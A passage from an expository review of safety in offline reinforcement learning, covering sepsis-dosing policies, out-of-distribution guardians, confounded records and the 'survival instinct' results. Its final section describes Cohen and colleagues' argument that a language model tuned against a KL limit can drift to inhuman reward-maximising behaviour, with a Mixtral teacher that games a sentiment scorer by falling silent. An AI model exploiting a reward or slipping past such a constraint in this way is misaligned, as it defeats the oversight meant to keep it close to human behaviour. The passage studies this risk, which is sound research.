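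Missing measurements caused more errors. When Alif and colleagues hid whether a patient had diabetes, the share of wrong comparisons rose from 7.5 to 43.7 percent. Confidence intervals that accounted fully for limited data were valid, but they covered at least 94 percent of the possible range and settled no comparisons.

With real patients nobody knows the true values, but researchers can remove some sources of bias. They can fit the evaluator only to patients the learner never used, ideally from another hospital, and choose all settings before looking at its scores. They can also run the simulator silently beside clinicians and compare its forecasts with what happens. *EHR-MPC* lists this kind of prospective validation among the field's open problems. Silent running tests forecasts only for the treatments clinicians choose, so if the policy would choose a different treatment, the effect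 of that choice remains untested until someone follows the policy's advice.

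## When familiar behaviour is not safe behaviour

A policy could still harm patients even if the guardian made no mistakes and the model was accurate, because hospital records contain many examples of some harmful treatments. They also contain few examples of some harmless ones. The table gives an example from sepsis treatment for each combination of harm and coverage, with vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

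| Case | Example | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | A vasopressor dose of 0.15 for a patient with common readings | Accepts |
| Familiar and harmful | A jump of more than 0.75 in the vasopressor dose from one decision to the next | Accepts where records are plentiful |
| Unfamiliar and safe | A dose of 0.15 for a patient with a rare mix of readings who would respond normally | Rejects |
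| Unfamiliar and harmful | Changing the fluid dose by tens of litres every four hours, as CPO did without a guardian | Rejects |

Fang and colleagues, who infer safety limits from medical records, put typical vasopressor doses at 0.1 to 0.2 and warn that sudden changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. They found that physicians changed the dose by more than 0.75 in 2.45 percent of cases. At that rate, a dataset of 100,000 decisions would contain 2,450 such jumps, and a guardian that requires ten records per pair would probably accept many of them.

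An OOD budget also doesn't limit how often a policy uses an accepted pair. In the same comparison, a policy trained with the standard algorithm DDPG made such jumps in 21 percent of cases, more than eight times as often as the physicians. If the data covered all those pairs, the policy's OOD cost would still be zero. An occupancy penalty would discourage the increase in jumps.

Yan and colleagues keep separate clinical limits because the records may contain unsafe interventions, and because rewarding a better organ failure score does not guarantee that every state along the way is safe. The limits on oxygen and urine output apply however familiar a treatment is, but they cannot catch harms that neither measures, such as those from a sudden vasopressor change, because neither limit concerns blood pressure.

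### The survival instinct

Keeping a policy close to its training data makes it somewhat safer when the people who produced the data mostly acted safely. In Yan and colleagues' simulator, guarded TRPO produced fewer unsafe oxygen and urine readings than the clinicians did, although it had no limit on either.

Stronger evidence comes from simulated robots. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies, many of them with the true reward replaced by zero, random numbers or its negative. The table shows results for ATAC, a pessimistic offline algorithm, on a hopping robot whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps and end early if it falls. The results cover two datasets, one from a partly trained policy and the other from random actions.

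| Policy | Score, partly trained data | Steps | Score, random data | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 44.3 | 457 | 1.2 | 22 |
| Imitation | 53.3 | 541 | 3.6 | 93 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 | 5.6 | 79 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 | 22.6 | 714 |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 999 | 18.4 | 553 |
| ATAC, negative reward | 91.5 | 998 | 30.5 | 959 |

The negative reward penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forward. The robot did both anyway, and with data from the partly trained policy it scored higher than when it was trained on the true reward.

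A pessimistic learner assumes that anything outside the data is bad. Li and colleagues had removed the transitions in which the robot falls from the datasets with wrong rewards, so falling led out of the data and the learner avoided it. They call this tendency a survival instinct, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_\mu}^{\pi} \le 0$$

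where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $c_\mu$ is 1 for pairs outside the support and 0 for the rest. This is the guardian's constraint with a budget of zero and the boundary at the edge of the support. Nobody has to add it, because the pessimism already has that effect. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, among others. It relies on such learners doing well under every reward that matches the training reward on the data, however low that reward is elsewhere.

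For a policy trained on a wrong reward to perform well, the data must meet two conditions. First, they must cover everything the best policy does. Second, any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. Li and colleagues call this second condition positive data bias. It can arise when recordings stop at a failure, because the longest recordings then show the best behaviour. It also holds when the data come from an optimal policy, because a policy can then stay within the data only by following the optimal one.

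Safety alone requires less. The data must contain only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within them.

The dose example fails the positive bias condition. Every policy stays within the support for all ten decisions, so with a reward of zero the learning objective does not favour one dose over another.

### Where the instinct fails

Some of the robot data also lack this bias. A simulated running robot never ends an episode early, so all its recordings are equally long. On a mixture of expert and weaker data for that robot, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but only 41.0 with the negative reward, while the recorded behaviour scored 64.4. On varied data for the hopping robot, the score fell from 101.5 to 48.1, although the robot still stayed upright for an average of 910 steps. A policy could stay within those data in many ways, most of them slow.

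Li and colleagues also tested CQL, which did much worse. On one dataset for a walking robot, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with a reward of zero. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the data contained no falls, so the zero reward may not have caused the low score.

The way the experiments were tuned is a weakness that matters more for hospitals. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, mostly different strengths of pessimism, and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. They therefore used the true reward for tuning, although they withheld it from the learner. A hospital cannot try out four policies on patients to choose a setting.

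They tested safety more directly on 16 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, which simulates robots among hazards. They deleted every recorded transition that had a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest with the true reward. ATAC was safe on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task was safe on seven. However, a policy counted as safe if its total cost was no more than about 34 per episode, and even ATAC's lowest total was about 17. The filtered data contained no costs, so the policies either left the data or reached danger from states that looked safe.

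### Harmful and confounded records

The survival instinct also preserves flaws in the records. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can inherit racial or gender bias this way, and that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct it. If clinicians routinely undertreat pain in one group of patients, undertreatment is the familiar choice for that group.

Deleting harmful records, as in the Safety-Gymnasium test, works only if someone can recognise them. This can be hard, as it is with high vasopressor doses. Fang and colleagues cite a study that links doses above 1 to a 90 percent mortality rate, but sicker patients receive higher doses, so we cannot tell from this rate how many of those deaths the drug caused.

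Fang and colleagues also show that physicians give different vasopressor doses to patients with the same current readings because they consider the patients' histories. If the learner's state omits that history, the effect of the history is confounded with that of the dose.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same current readings, but half have been declining for hours and half are stable. Physicians give 90 percent of the declining patients a high dose and 90 percent of the stable patients a low one. The high dose lowers the death rate of declining patients from 50 to 40 percent, while 10 percent of stable patients die on either dose.

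| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Declining patients | 180 of 450 die | 25 of 50 die |
| Stable patients | 5 of 50 die | 45 of 450 die |
| All patients | 37% die | 14% die |

A learner given only the bottom row chooses the low dose for everyone and predicts that 14 percent of patients will die. The actual figure would be 30 percent, compared with 25.5 percent under the physicians. The guardian accepts both doses because each has 500 records. Adding a million more records would not change the percentages.

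Fang and colleagues address this by inferring the limits from the whole treatment history. In their tests, policies trained under these limits never gave excessive doses or made sudden changes, whereas physicians sometimes did both. But history helps only with causes that someone recorded, and adding it to the state gives the guardian more dimensions to cover.

### Data that contain no danger

Data with only safe behaviour do not show where danger begins. When a robot is about to hit something during data collection, staff stop it. The recording then ends in a state that counts as safe, although the robot would otherwise have crashed a moment later.

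Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. Their method, PROCO, fills the gap with written knowledge:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and its safety rule, and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. For oxygen, it might count readings below 94 percent as unsafe when the rule says 92.
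2. The program checks this function on up to 100 unsafe examples, all of which it must flag, and on the safe data, of which it may flag only a limited share. If it fails, the language model tries again.
3. A learned model simulates short continuations from recorded states, with some noise in the actions, and the program keeps those that end in a violation.
4. From these, the program learns which states are already beyond rescue.

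The last step uses the value

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is positive in unsafe states and at most zero in safe ones. If $V_h^*(s)$ is positive, even the best policy starting from $s$ will reach an unsafe state.

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained three existing methods with and without PROCO. LSPC is Koirala and colleagues' method. A cost of at most 1 counts as safe, and a reward of 1 equals the best recorded return.

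| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

Policies that simply imitated the safe data were unsafe on every task, which is direct evidence that learning from safe records alone does not make a policy safe. The safety standard was stricter than Li and colleagues', since a cost of 1 here means a total of 10 per episode. None of ATAC's nine safe results would have met this standard.

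The policies lost most of their reward in becoming safer. With PROCO, FISOR's reward was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, so some of those policies may be safe mainly because they do very little.

Like state correction, PROCO relies on its learned model's predictions just outside the data. The strict cost function reduces this reliance by treating states closer to the recorded ones as unsafe, so the model has fewer unfamiliar steps to predict. On the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, longer simulations made the policies less safe. Using DeepSeek R1 as the language model also gave less safe results than using o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

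### When the world changes

All these methods assume that the environment still works as it did during data collection, which Li and colleagues describe as a common assumption of offline learning. A guardian cannot check this assumption because it measures how often a pair occurs, not what happens afterwards.

Suppose an antibiotic cured 90 percent of patients in a hospital's records, but the bacteria have since become resistant and the drug now cures 60 percent. The patients and the drug still match those in the records, so the guardian accepts the treatment and the model still predicts a 90 percent cure rate. Adding more old records would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting its prediction.

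Some offline methods prepare for change by optimising for the worst environment within a set distance of the recorded one. According to Li and colleagues, most of these methods need to know an upper limit on the change in advance, and old records cannot supply one.

A hospital can instead compare predictions with outcomes once the policy is in use. If it raises an alarm when six or more of 20 patients are not cured, it has an 87 percent chance of detecting the drop to 60 percent, and about a 1 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. But by then about eight of the 20 patients will have received a drug that did not work.

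### Harmful plans made of familiar steps

Suppose a drug damages the kidneys after ten days of use, and clinicians always stop it after five. If the state does not include the number of days on the drug, each further dose looks like the doses in the training data. A policy could continue the drug for 20 days with an OOD cost of zero, and the model would predict no harm because no recorded patient took the drug for long enough to be harmed.

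Adding the number of days to the state solves this case, since the guardian would then reject a dose on the sixth day. More generally, if the state contains everything relevant and the model is accurate, the model will predict the harm caused by a sequence of steps. A cost limit can then prevent that harm, provided that someone has defined a cost for it.

### Staying close to an imitator

Language models raise a similar problem. Developers train a model to imitate human text, then train it to earn a reward while a limit on the KL divergence keeps it close to the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can stay close to the imitator without staying close to what the imitated people would do.

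Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, because the person's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always take an action that the imitator would take once in 22,000 times.

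The general argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out.
2. An optimiser can find those actions and make them likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

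Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem for an idealised imitator that combines every computable explanation of the person's behaviour, giving more weight to shorter programs. For each explanation, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight, so a policy can switch to maximising reward while diverging from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits.

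More training data helps very little, because the optimiser then only has to wait for a slightly more complicated new event. The bound does depend on the length of the extra program, however. If the program takes 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, so we can't conclude anything from the theorem about a total budget of 10 or 20 nats. But a limit of 0.1 nats per token, the fragments of text that a language model produces, allows a total of 693 nats after about 7,000 tokens.

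In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, one copy of the language model Mixtral played a student, and another served as the imitator for a teacher. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The program that scored sentiment gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5.

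The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the imitator itself gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, lengthening the conversation made empty replies more frequent, even though the budget per token was smaller. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original imitator's conversations over the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time, and over the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time.

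Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so they infer that the policy's behaviour was further from people's than from the imitator's. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it. They also acknowledge that the experiment does not test the third premise, and that the imitator and the training were too weak to show the full failure described in the theorem.

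The argument relies on an event that has never happened before, so it applies only partly to a guardian. A guardian that checks the state as well as the action should reject many situations involving such an event, but only if the state records it. If the state is an entire conversation, almost every state is new, and a strict guardian would reject nearly everything.

As a remedy, they propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three models put an action at 30, 20 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it 0. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy diverges from the person no more than it diverges from this imitator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. The peer-reviewed version,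 by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), still presents it as a theoretical alternative.

In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can often judge a result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that avoiding inhuman behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

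A third reader compared the silent teacher to an adversarial example and suggested checking behaviour at several scales, since a conversation can look normal token by token but strange in summary. The reader said this idea still needed testing. Another remarked that normal behaviour is not necessarily safe. This also limits the proposed remedy, which guards only against things the imitated people never do, and not against their harmful habits.
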